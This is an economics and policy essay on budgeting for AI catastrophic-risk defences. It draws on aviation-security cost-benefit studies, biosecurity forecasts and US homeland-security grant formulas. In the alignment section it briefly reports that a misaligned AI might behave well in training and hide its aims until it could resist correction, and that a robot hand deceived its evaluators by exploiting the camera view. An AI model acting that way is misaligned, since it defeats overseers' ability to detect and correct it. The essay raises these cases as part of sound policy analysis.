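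Danial Lashkari, an economist at the bank, also discussed Jones's paper in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He admired its boldness but questioned most of its inputs. In his slides, he put two question marks beside the effectiveness figure of 0.01. He thought COVID-19 was a poor model for AI, since people could see the deaths and knew what the countermeasures cost. He suggested climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it, and the probabilities involved are easier to estimate.

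Lashkari also doubted that anyone can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, as Jones tries to. Most proposals for reducing the danger would also change how companies build AI. If a rule delays a model by six months, the lost income is part of the cost of safety, though no government budget includes it. Investment in AI was then about 1 percent of American GDP, so Jones's minimum would have about equalled the whole industry's investment.

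Two of his other comments affect how an official should use any such model. First, Jones counts only death, which leaves out outcomes such as mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power. A budget that covers those outcomes needs a separate estimate of the losses. Second, the model assumes a single decision for a whole decade, although the country will learn about the danger as AI spreads. An official who expects to learn a good deal in the next two years has a reason to start with cheap measures that can grow quickly and to avoid expensive commitments that are hard to reverse.

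### The models and the budgets

Jones said in an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The table compares yearly sums and assumes an American GDP of $31 trillion.

| Yearly sum | Amount | Multiple of the testing centre's appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, main case | $4.9 trillion | 490,000 |
| Jones, average of the simulations | $2.5 trillion | 250,000 |
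| Jones, suggested minimum of 1% of GDP | $310 billion | 31,000 |
| Jones, figure he called easy to justify in August 2025 | $100 billion | 10,000 |
| Homeland security spending added by 2009 | $75 billion | 7,500 |
| Jones's simple rule, with ten years of cost | $56 billion | 5,600 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package | $40 billion | 4,000 |
| American asteroid defence, 2025 | $300 million | 30 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | about $80 million | 8 |
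| Testing centre, as the House bill would authorise | $20 million | 2 |
| Testing centre, appropriation | $10 million | 1 |

The last rows understate what governments spend, since biodefence and cybersecurity programmes also reduce some of the danger. Even so, after Jones's mistake is corrected, the recommended budget under the rule is still thousands of times the centre's. But that figure rests on the same guess about effectiveness, and in the main case of the same model, the corrected recommendation is to spend nothing.

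The spending levels in the middle of the table have a precedent. After the September 11 attacks, the United States added security spending worth about half a percent of its 2009 GDP, and most of that spending failed the break-even test. Jones's suggested minimum is twice that share of GDP, to guard against a catastrophe that has not happened.

### How fast the money could do any good

Jones assumes that the country can spend at the full rate from the first day, but AI safety research could not use the money that quickly. MATS Research, which trains people for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. They reported a shortage of senior researchers, who can each supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. As a result, organisations with money still turn down promising applicants. The report summarises impressions, and MATS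 has an interest in the demand for training, but other evidence supports the same conclusion.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field this year. It also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Funders leave good projects without money because they lack the staff to assess them. One of the largest funders tripled its technical team in a year, and the paper suggests that growing any faster might lower the quality of its decisions.

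If every fellow who finishes this year were hired at a cost of $350,000 a year, the Institute for Progress's estimate for a technical expert at a government centre, together they would cost less than $900 million a year. If the field spends $300 million a year now and doubles its spending every year, it would take ten years to reach the $310 billion that Jones suggests as a minimum, and by then the period of danger he considers would be over.

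Automation might help, because AI agents can already write much of the code for experiments. The people MATS interviewed expected this to reduce the need for junior staff and increase the need for people with the judgement to check the agents' work. If so, the field could absorb more money by buying more computing power, but it would still be short of senior researchers.

Other defences could use more money sooner, because a government can order vaccines, protective equipment and pathogen monitoring from existing industries. That is one reason these items make up 94 percent of Shulman and Thornley's package. An official with a suddenly large budget will find it easiest to spend on biological threats, regardless of how much of the danger comes from loss of control. Research will probably achieve more with a budget that grows by a planned amount each year, and includes early money for training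 supervisors and hiring grant officers, than with a single large sum.

### Who should pay

The companies that create the danger could pay for the defences, although everyone so far has assumed that taxpayers will. Economists usually prefer to charge the companies, because a company that bears the cost of a risk has a reason to reduce it. At present each developer keeps the profit from moving fast, while everyone shares the danger. Jones compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer reasons that the others will race whatever it does, so it may as well race too. He asks whether governments should tax graphics processors, the chips that run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research.

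Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harmful activity, compensate the people it harms, and pay for oversight that is otherwise hard to fund. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit payments. In the United States, a tax bill can also pass the Senate with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most new regulation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The proposals they describe, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax on the shares of large AI companies, would mostly fund public wealth, workers or infrastructure, and none is mainly intended to prevent catastrophe.

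A tax that raises money is easier to design than one that makes AI safer, because electricity and chips are easier to measure than danger. A tax on processors would apply the same rate to a hospital's diagnostic system and a reckless experiment, so it would shrink both without making either safer. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move their computing to countries with lower taxes or pass the cost on to customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues, who found that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

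Governments could instead require developers to do more safety research themselves. Gan's paper examines who would lose out. A laboratory divides its computing power among building stronger models, safety research and serving customers, so more for safety means less for one of the others. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking it from development harms them later, because it delays both better models and the release of computing power when development ends. In Gan's main case, taking it from customers does less harm if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of the computing power once development ends. Otherwise, some should come from development too.

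Such a rule could have a large effect without any public spending. In the same scenario, giving up 11.5 percent of customers' services during the period of rapid development lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the chance falls to 14 percent. These figures, like Jones's, depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is. Regulators would also have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, and some research does both.

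Liability requires whoever caused the harm to compensate the victims, so it distinguishes careful developers from careless ones better than a tax does. It works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss to the public is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $5 billion. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability also pays out only after a disaster, so it cannot fund the research that might have prevented it.

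Liability is therefore the better tool for cyberattacks and other losses that a developer could cover, and it costs the treasury little. Governments need to have rules and money in place before the largest disasters happen. A tiny tax would raise as much as the field can use today. A levy of 0.03 percent on AI investment, at the level Lashkari reported, would pay for the $84 million testing centre.

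## Testing each defence separately

A levy could pay for a testing centre, but an official still has to decide whether the centre is a better purchase than vaccines or alignment research. Evaluating a whole budget does not help with that choice. The extra American spending on homeland security failed the break-even test as a whole, but some of its measures probably saved lives cheaply, while others achieved almost nothing. Airline security is a clear example because Stewart and Mueller costed each of its parts separately.

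### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008) compared two ways to stop hijackers from flying an airliner into a building. Strengthened cockpit doors, which regulators required on more than 6,000 planes after 2001, cost about $40 million a year, including the fuel to carry the extra weight. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights, cost about $900 million a year, including the fares that airlines lost on the marshals' seats.

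They estimated the lives saved in four steps:

1. Without new security, they assumed, an attack like the one in 2001 would happen every ten years and kill an average of 300 people a year.
2. They credited the measures that come before boarding, such as intelligence and passenger screening, with removing 50 percent of the risk.
3. They divided the other 50 percent equally among doors, marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back, which gave each 16.67 percent.
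4. Marshals can help only on the flights they take. Press reports put that at under 5 percent of flights. Stewart and Mueller used 10 percent, because marshals may choose the riskier ones, and so cut the marshals' share to 1.67 percent.

On these figures, the doors save 50 lives a year at $800,000 per life, well under the agencies' usual limit of $10 million, and the marshals save five a year at $180 million per life.

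The equal division in step 3 and the rate of one attack every ten years are both guesses. The attack rate does not affect the ranking, because both measures guard against the same event. If such an attack came once a century, each cost per life would be ten times higher, and the marshals would still cost 225 times as much per life as the doors. An official can therefore rank defences against one disaster without knowing how likely it is, but needs the probability to decide whether to buy even the best of them. The doors cost less than $10 million per life if the attack would otherwise happen at least once in 125 years.

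The ranking also holds when the risk reductions change. The doors meet the $10 million limit as long as they remove at least 1.33 percent of the risk. The marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if they were the only defence that worked.

### What each layer adds

Governments rarely rely on one defence. The American airport security agency lists about 20 layers, from intelligence to the passengers themselves. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, treated a hijacking as a series of obstacles, all of which the hijackers have to pass:

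> chance of success = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × …

Each letter is the chance that one obstacle stops the plot. The assumed chances are 10 percent for each of 11 measures before boarding, 5 percent for passengers, 10 percent for the crew, 1 percent for other police officers on board and 75 percent for the locked door. On these numbers, about 93 percent of plots fail even without the marshals, who can stop only some of the rest.

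The table uses their probabilities to show how the marshals' value falls as other defences are added. It uses their average loss of $50 billion per attack and the marshals' later cost of $1.2 billion a year.

| Defences already in place | Hijackings that get past them | Percentage points the marshals add | Attempts needed to justify the marshals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 1 every 4 years |
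| Measures before boarding | 31% | 3.1 | 3 every 4 years |
| Those, plus passengers, crew, police and locked doors | 6.6% | 0.7 | 3.6 a year |
| All of those, plus a second barrier and armed pilots on half of flights | 0.8% | 0.08 | 29 a year |

Stewart and Mueller round the 0.7 up to 1 and put the threshold at 2.4 attempts a year, which is still far more than anyone has seen.

The second barrier is a light gate that the crew unfolds whenever the cockpit door opens in flight. Fitting one to every American airliner would cost $13.5 million a year and stop about 5 percent of all hijackings, so it would break even if there were one attempt every 200 years. They proposed buying the barriers, doubling the $22 million a year spent on training and arming pilots, and cutting the marshals' budget by three quarters. That package would cost about $360 million a year and add 5.8 points. Using the same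 probabilities, the existing marshals and armed pilots cost about $1.2 billion and added roughly 2.2 points.

Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, repeated the exercise for a bomb that a passenger carries aboard. They valued each layer by removing it from the model and measuring the protection lost. They assumed 0.15 attempts a year and a $25 billion loss from a successful one.

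| Measure | Yearly cost against bombs | Points lost without it | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers and cabin crew who fight back | $0.75 million | 2.8 | $140 |
| FBI and police | $125 million | 2.3 | $0.69 |
| Sniffer dogs | $32 million | 0.37 | $0.44 |
| Checkpoint screening | $900 million | 3.5 | $0.15 |
| Intelligence | $362.5 million | 1.2 | $0.12 |
| Officers who watch for suspicious behaviour | $50 million | 0.07 | $0.05 |
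| Air marshals | $105.5 million | 0.07 | $0.02 |

Only the first measure in the table returns more than it costs. Stewart and Mueller also call the police and the dogs acceptable, because they require a return of only 33 cents per dollar spent. They base this threshold on a British workplace safety rule that requires employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An official who applies this standard to sniffer dogs should also apply it to AI defences.

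The official should also recalculate after every cut. Without the four measures at the bottom of the table, a bomber's chance of success would almost double, from 6.9 percent to about 12.5 percent, a larger increase than the sum of their separate effects. But extra layers add little protection to a system that is already good. Israel's airline El Al interviews all its passengers and puts marshals on every flight. Copying it would raise the share of plots stopped from 93.1 to 96.6 percent and, by Stewart and Mueller's rough estimate, raise American aviation security spending from $10 billion a year to $100 billion.

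### Attackers who go elsewhere

Plotters might adapt by tricking an innocent traveller into carrying the bomb, which would defeat the no-fly list and most police work. In the model, this lowers the share of plots stopped to 88.6 percent. But the bomb would then need a timer or a pressure trigger, making it more likely to fail. Accounting for this raises the share to 91.2 percent.

Switching targets, which Stewart and Mueller consider the most sensible response for attackers, matters more. When attackers switch, the benefit of airline security is the loss from the attack it prevents minus the loss from the attack that replaces it. If half of all thwarted bombers attack a railway station instead and do $5 billion of damage, the benefit of stopping a $25 billion airliner bombing drops by a tenth. If the substitute attack were as destructive as the original, the benefit would drop by half.

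A defence can also help an attacker. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used the strengthened cockpit door to lock the captain out, then crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. By the 2008 estimate, strengthened doors take three years to save that many lives in the United States.

### A procedure for AI defences

An official can put the same five questions to any proposed defence against AI:

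1. Which disaster would it prevent?
2. Which step towards that disaster would it block?
3. What would it cost, including costs to companies and the public?
4. How much risk would it remove beyond what existing defences already remove?
5. What would an attacker or a developer do instead?

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the think tank GovAI, models an epidemic started on purpose by a lone attacker. He estimates how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how many attacks would spread and how many people would die. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of 0.15 percent. If AI could teach laboratory skills and help to plan an attack, and nobody added safeguards, the chance would rise to 1.0 percent. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion. Eleven experts and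 superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower figures, from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent.

The estimates are very uncertain, and the higher one ranges from 0.15 to 13 percent. Their structure is still useful because it shows where each defence would act. Safeguards in AI models reduce the number of people who could make a virus, checks on DNA orders help catch those who try, and vaccines reduce deaths.

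| Defence | Step it blocks | Cost | Published estimate of effect | What might happen instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Getting the material | Falls mainly on suppliers | Yes, combined with model safeguards | Attackers use a supplier that does not check |
| Detection and countermeasures | Spread and deaths | £165 million in Britain's package | None for the British programme | Attackers choose a pathogen without a vaccine |
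| Government testing of models | Release of a dangerous model | $10 million a year in the United States | None | Developers release the model anyway |
| Alignment research | Training a system with the wrong aims | Up to $10 billion over ten years, with governance work | None | Developers use the gains to move faster |

### Biological defences

Laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, and some suppliers check who is ordering and what they order. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls the current checks uneven. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends requiring them for private-sector orders as well.

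The best estimate of what safeguards would achieve comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The experts' median estimate was that, if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be 1.25 percent. It would fall to 0.4 percent if governments required DNA screening and developers kept their most advanced models private and made the safeguards hard to bypass.

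Cutting the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points would save an expected 850 lives a year. If the deaths fell evenly across the world, about 35 of those lives would be American, worth about $350 million a year. Larger epidemics would raise that figure.

The experts judged the two defences together, so their answer does not show how much screening would help on its own. If both were equally effective, whichever came first would remove 0.54 points and the other only 0.31. The estimate also assumes that developers keep their models private, but some already publish capable models that anyone can run and modify. An attacker could use one of those, so the safeguards would achieve less than the experts assumed.

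A controlled trial has tested one step in the chain. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6 percent completed the three main tasks, against 5.2 percent of those who also had AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecasts had been 12 and 27 percent respectively. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

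A written test had suggested the opposite. An OpenAI model had already matched a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, which most of the experts had not expected until after 2030. The trial is better evidence of what novices can do in the laboratory, but it covered only the models of mid-2025. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent if a later trial found a fivefold improvement. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the danger that screening guards against is growing.

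### Testing models

Several companies already test their own models for biological risks, so a government test adds only the findings that a company's testers miss or would not disclose. Nobody has published an estimate of how much risk the government test removes.

Righetti's model gives a rough threshold instead. If the 12,000 extra deaths fell evenly across the world, about 500 would be American. To break even, the $84 million centre that the Institute for Progress proposed would have to save between eight and nine American lives a year. That means removing about one sixtieth of the extra risk, or one thirtieth on the reviewers' lower figures. This seems achievable if a bad test result can delay a release until the developer adds safeguards, but even one sixtieth may be too much to expect if developers can ignore the results.

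### Alignment research

Alignment research acts earlier, by changing how developers train a system, and it addresses loss of control rather than misuse. Without a measurement of its effect, the official can only calculate how much risk a programme would have to remove to justify its cost. On Ord's estimate, a $10 billion programme would have to remove at least 0.15 percent of the risk.

Research on making AI systems more reliable could bring less benefit if developers respond by releasing more powerful systems sooner, just as better brakes can encourage faster driving. The official should ask whether the research comes with any commitment about when developers will use it.

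The aviation formula also fits AI defences less well than airport ones, because it treats each layer as independent. Stewart and Mueller think this is roughly true of airports, where a sniffer dog works equally well whether or not there is a marshal on the plane. But AI defences can depend on each other in two ways.

Some defences are worth more together than separately. Shulman and Thornley warn that a capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to behave well in training and hide those aims until it could resist correction. Such a system would also pass a government test. Research into reading a model's internal workings could help the test detect hidden aims, and the test could show researchers which problems to work on. Vaccines and early detection of outbreaks are also worth more together, since a warning saves few lives if there is nothing to give people.

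Some defences can fail together. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90 percent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 1 percent get through. If both rely on the same underlying model and the same tricks get past both, 10 percent get through, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

### Benefits without a catastrophe

Some defences are useful even if no AI catastrophe ever threatens. Mueller and Stewart make a similar point about the Los Angeles police, who also direct traffic and arrest burglars. An official can estimate these benefits from past losses instead of forecasts.

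Shulman and Thornley test their pandemic measures separately. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which implies a yearly chance of 1 percent. Cutting that to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion. They think a cut of that size is easily achievable.

The margin for the package is thin. The water-monitoring observatory costs about $12 billion a year, so it has to remove about 8 percent of the risk of a COVID-sized pandemic to justify its cost. The federal biodefence plan costs about $18 billion a year and has to remove 11 percent. If such pandemics come only once in 200 years, both thresholds double. But the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed toll later passed 1.2 million, so the true loss was probably higher and the thresholds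 lower. The argument is persuasive for the cheapest measures but less certain for the whole package.

Cyber-defence offers a similar benefit. An American programme that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing about 5 percent of the nearly $21 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. But much of that total is fraud, which fixing a power station's software would not prevent. The official should compare each programme's cost with the losses it could prevent. For example, Britain's £130 million for cyber-defence should be compared with the cost of attacks on infrastructure and businesses.

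### Work that pays off only in the worst case

If officials fund only defences that pay for themselves in ordinary years, they will neglect those that are useful mainly in a catastrophe. In a hypothetical example, a cyber-defence programme and an alignment research programme each cost $1 billion a year. The cyber-defence programme prevents $700 million of ordinary losses, so it needs only $300 million of benefit from preventing catastrophes to break even. The alignment programme prevents no ordinary losses, so it needs the full $1 billion. If its catastrophe benefit were $5 billion, it would be a much better purchase, but a rule that counted only ordinary losses would reject it.

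Public money may also achieve less when spent on defences with large everyday benefits. Banks and power companies already buy cyber-defence because they bear the losses from attacks, so government spending may partly replace their own. Nobody has a similar reason to pay for preventing human extinction. Spending on familiar threats also does not necessarily protect against extreme ones. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it unsuited to the worst biological threats.

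On their figures, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still justify funding AI safety, but only if officials count the deaths in a catastrophe. Their argument about COVID-sized outbreaks leaves those deaths out to avoid disputed forecasts. If officials left them out when assessing every programme, alignment research would get no funding.

The best reason to prefer defences with everyday benefits is that those benefits show whether a defence works, as when hospital staff see that a vaccine prevents illness. Alignment research has some evidence of this kind, because today's systems already pursue the wrong aims in small ways. Shulman and Thornley describe a robot hand that learned to exploit the camera's view so that the people judging it thought it was doing its task when it wasn't. Researchers can check whether a new training method stops such behaviour, though success on a robot hand may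 not carry over to a system far more capable than its makers.

An official could first subtract a programme's everyday benefits from its cost, then set aside part of the budget for work that has few such benefits. Proposals for that part would compete only with one another. If they all guard against loss of control, the official can compare them as Stewart and Mueller compared the doors and the marshals, without first deciding how likely the disaster is.

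## Dividing the money among states and cities

An official who has chosen which defences to buy may still have to decide where the money goes. The United States faced this choice after September 2001, when Congress set out to help the local police, fire and ambulance crews who would reach an attack first. It used a formula grant, which divides money among places by a rule fixed in advance. Federal agencies awarded more than $50 billion in preparedness grants from 2002 to 2018, according to *Homeland Security Grant Program* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal programmes for Congress.

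### The formula of 2001

The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law six weeks after the attacks, guaranteed every state at least 0.75 percent of the total. Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico counted as states, and four smaller territories got 0.25 percent each. Shawn Reese (2004), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes in *First Responder Grant Formulas* that the act did not explain how to divide the rest, and that the Department of Homeland Security chose to divide it by population. Brunet (2005), in *Grant Funding to State and Local Governments and Systematic Assessment of Vulnerability*, traces the rule to a Justice Department programme that predated the attacks and had only $51.8 million to share out in 1999.

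Suppose the fund is $1 billion. The 52 places that count as states get $7.5 million each and the four territories get $2.5 million each, which uses up $400 million. The other $600 million is divided by population and comes to about $1.75 a head. At today's populations, the guaranteed $7.5 million adds $12.75 a head in Wyoming, for a total of about $14.50, and 19 cents a head in California, for a total of just under $2. If the department divided the whole fund by population, every state and territory would get $2.90 a head.

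Wyoming's grant was too small to matter much, although critics made the state the symbol of waste. Brunet calculated that giving the whole grant to California in 2003 would have added 45 cents per Californian. The guarantee is expensive because so many places benefit from it. In the $1 billion example, it moves about $150 million from the larger states to the smaller states and territories.

The table shows what three states received per resident. The 2004 figures come from *FY2003 and FY2004 State Allocations for Selected Homeland Security Assistance Programs* (Reese 2006), and the 2005 figures come from the state totals and populations in the Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal Year 2005 Homeland Security Grant Program*.

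| Programme | Wyoming | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| State grants, 2004 | $28.60 | $3.79 | $4.08 |
| Law enforcement grants, 2004 | $8.40 | $1.13 | $1.21 |
| City programme, 2004 | 0 | $4.03 | $4.18 |
| State grants, 2005 | $18.00 | $2.41 | $2.57 |
| Law enforcement grants, 2005 | $6.60 | $0.88 | $0.94 |
| City programme, 2005 | 0 | $4.22 | $11.54 |

The formula applied to the state and law enforcement grants, but the department divided the city programme's money according to its own view of the risk. Counting only state grants, Wyoming got seven times as much per head as New York in both 2004 and 2005. With all three programmes included, it got four times as much in 2004 and 1.6 times as much in 2005, so both sides could support their case with accurate figures.

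### Risk or politics

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, warned that the grants risked becoming "general revenue sharing", money every state gets simply for being a state. It accepted that every state and city needs some basic capacity for emergencies, but wanted federal money allocated by risk and vulnerability, with Washington and New York City at the top of the list. The formula treated those two cities very differently. Washington got a state grant of $24.17 a head in 2004, about the same as Vermont and North Dakota, because all three have small populations.

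Brunet suggested that states with more influence in Congress might receive more money, but did not test the idea. In 2004, every state's grant was almost exactly $12.6 million plus $3.43 per resident, so neither the risk of attack nor a governor's lobbying could have affected any one state's grant. Any political influence must have affected the formula itself.

The fight over reform supports the same conclusion. In 2004 the House of Representatives voted to cut the guarantee to 0.25 percent, or 0.45 percent for states on an international border. The Senate, where Wyoming has as many votes as California, voted to give each state either 0.75 percent or its share by population, whichever was larger, from part of the fund. The two chambers could not agree, so they passed a resolution that Congress must settle the matter the following year. In 2005 the House voted for the same percentages, and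 the Senate passed a guarantee of 0.55 percent (Reese 2005, *Homeland Security Grant Formulas*). The reform did not become law until August 2007.

Giving officials discretion did not guarantee that the money followed risk. Under the city programme, New York State's urban areas received $198.5 million in 2003, $80.2 million in 2004 and $221.1 million in 2005. Their share of the programme's national budget fell from 27 to 11 percent and then rose to 26 percent. The danger to New York, relative to other cities, is unlikely to have more than halved and then more than doubled in two years.

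### What the 2007 reform changed

The new law told the department to divide all the state grants by risk and by how well each state planned to use the money, and then to top up any state that fell below a minimum. It cut the minimum from 0.75 to 0.375 percent, and later to 0.35 percent, but applied the new percentage to the state and city programmes combined, a much larger sum. Reese and Maguire (2008) show in *Distribution of Homeland Security Grants in FY2007 and P.L. 110-53* that each state's guarantee was $6.75 million in 2007, under the old rule, and would be the same in 2008, under the new one, if Congress supplied the full amount it had authorised. The guarantee had been $11.25 million in 2005, but it fell because Congress cut the programmes.

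Ten years later the minimum mattered more within the state programme, because Congress had cut state grants more than city grants. GAO found that in 2018 the department divided 55 percent of the state money by risk and spent the other 45 percent on minimums, compared with 40 percent under the 2001 formula. The number of states that received little more than the minimum rose from 19 in 2008 to 37 in 2018. In 2012, for instance, New Mexico got $2.8 million, of which $56,000 was based on its risk, while New York got $55.6 million, nearly all of it based on risk.

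The reform did tie the state money above the minimum to a risk score instead of population. Minimums also fell from about 25 percent of the combined state, law enforcement and city grants in 2005 to about 19 percent in 2018.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the grants for the department, scores the risk of the 100 largest metropolitan areas for the city programme. Since 2015 Congress has told it to fund only the highest-scoring areas that together make up as much as 85 percent of the national risk. That was 32 areas in 2018, down from 60 in 2008. FEMA puts areas with similar scores into the same funding band so that grants do not change sharply from year to year. In 2018 Orlando and San Antonio got $1.5 million each, and Pittsburgh and Portland got $2.5 million each.

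An area just below the cut-off gets nothing, so a small change in its score can decide whether it gets any money. San Antonio received money in only five of the eleven years from 2008 to 2018. A city that uses a grant to hire and train a bomb squad one year may have to find other money for the wages the next.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Dividing the money by risk works well only if the risk scores are accurate. In 2007 the department scored places on the kind of scale that Mueller and Stewart criticised, which adds the threat of an attack to the damage instead of multiplying them. The table uses invented scores for two cities to show how adding instead of multiplying changes their shares of the money.

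| | Threat (out of 20) | Damage (out of 80) | Score by adding | Share of money | Score by multiplying | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 2 | 70 | 72 | 59% | 140 | 20% |
| City B | 16 | 35 | 51 | 41% | 560 | 80% |

City A would suffer twice as much from an attack as City B, but an attack there is one-eighth as likely. City A's expected loss is therefore a quarter of City B's, yet adding the scores gives City A more money. Adding also makes the score respond too little to new information. If the threat to City A doubled, its expected loss would double, but its score would rise only from 72 to 74.

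Multiplying scores works only if they are proportional to what they measure. A threat score of 16 has to mean that an attack is eight times as likely as at a score of 2, not just that an analyst was much more worried. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found many of the department's risk models weak, partly because they were too complicated for anyone to check.

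FEMA later improved the scoring. Until 2011 it had treated every state and city as equally vulnerable, so vulnerability had no effect on the results. By 2018 its model gave consequences a weight of 50 percent, and threat and vulnerability 25 percent each, which suggests that it added the three scores together. Much of the risk score still depended on population, which alone counted for 30 percent, more than threat.

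The weights were a matter of judgement. In 2018 the department's leaders cut the weight for threat from 30 to 25 percent, reasoning that lone attackers could strike anywhere. GAO found that FEMA had not documented why it chose its weights, had not tested how much different weights would change the grants, and had never asked outside experts to review the model. FEMA accepted all three criticisms. In some earlier years, a small change in one measure would have replaced one city on the list with another.

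### Ranking places without measuring the danger

Even a better score would have left open how likely an attack was in any given city. Mueller and Stewart point out that New York may well be more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami. Before spending heavily on sea walls, city officials would want to know how likely a tsunami is, and a comparison with Columbus would not show them that.

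Suppose three cities have expected losses from terrorism of $400 million, $200 million and $100 million a year. A fund divided by risk gives them four-sevenths, two-sevenths and one-seventh of the money. If expected losses in all three fell by 99 percent, their shares would stay the same. The rule that the city programme should cover 85 percent of national risk has the same property, because it applies however small the total risk is. Ranking places by risk can help a department divide a budget, but it can't show whether the budget is justified or whether some of the money should be returned.

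Money also does not always do the most good in the places at high risk. Suppose another $1 million would remove 0.2 percent of an expected loss of $400 million in a city with strong defences, and 4 percent of an expected loss of $100 million in a city with few. The grant would prevent $800,000 of losses in the first city and $4 million in the second. The department partly allowed for this in 2007 by basing a third of each application's score on how effective the applicant's plans were likely to be.

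Lists of important sites caused a different problem because they included many minor ones. According to Mueller and Stewart, nearly half of federal homeland security spending went on protecting "critical infrastructure" and "key resources". Officials defined these categories as vital to the country, but they were filled with places whose loss would be an inconvenience. In 2006 the department's inspector general examined its database of 77,069 sites, which included a petting zoo and a popcorn business. Indiana had 8,591 entries, 50% more than New York and more than twice as many as California. States had supplied many of the entries and interpreted the instructions differently. The Congressional Research Service had warned that unless Congress defined risk and critical infrastructure, each state could use its own definition to argue for a large share of the money.

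### The case for a minimum

Defenders of the minimum argue that if New York hardens its stations, a terrorist may choose a softer target elsewhere, and nobody can be sure where. In June 2004 the attorney general announced a plot against a shopping mall in Columbus, a city few people would have ranked among the likeliest targets. This is a good reason to spread money across targets that might attract an attacker who has given up on New York, but a weak reason to give Wyoming seven times as much per head, since an attacker who wants many casualties has hundreds of larger places to try first.

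Joe Moore, Wyoming's homeland security chief, made a different case in Stateline's *On the Record* (2005). He said Wyoming's towns are far apart and winter storms close the roads, so each town has to cope alone until help arrives. He also said trucks and trains carry dangerous chemicals across the state. Wyoming's crews had used a bomb-disposal robot, bought with a federal grant, seven or eight times, once to destroy nine pipe bombs that the highway patrol had found in a car.

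Moore's equipment plainly did some good, but most of the dangers he described were accidents and storms. A grant to deal with these should compete with other spending on them, such as snowploughs and ambulances, but calling it counterterrorism exempts it from that comparison.

The best argument for a minimum is that some costs are fixed. An emergency planner, a laboratory that can identify anthrax or a radio system that lets police and firefighters talk to each other costs about the same in a small state as in a large one. Dividing the money by population alone could leave a small state with too little to buy any of them. By this argument, the minimum should equal the cost of such an item, but nobody appears to have derived the 0.75 percent figure that way.

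The minimum also helps a programme win votes in the Senate. The 26 least populous states have fewer than a fifth of the country's people but 52 of the 100 votes. If their senators would otherwise vote the programme down, moving $150 million of every $1 billion towards smaller places may be worthwhile to secure the rest. But the minimum also makes a programme hard to end, because every senator's state would lose money. It is worth accepting only when the programme is worth keeping, and by Mueller and Stewart's figures most of the extra homeland security spending was not worth keeping.

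If Congress guarantees every state a minimum share, the method affects how much money shifts to smaller places. The 2001 formula gave every state a flat sum first and then a share of the rest, so even California collected $7.5 million on top of its share by population. Congress could instead divide all the money by population or risk and top up only the states that fall below the guarantee, as the 2007 law requires. With a 0.75 percent guarantee and a $1 billion fund divided by population, the top-up method would shift about $70 million to smaller places, compared with $150 million under the 2001 formula, and every state would still get at least $7.5 million.

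### Which AI defences have a location

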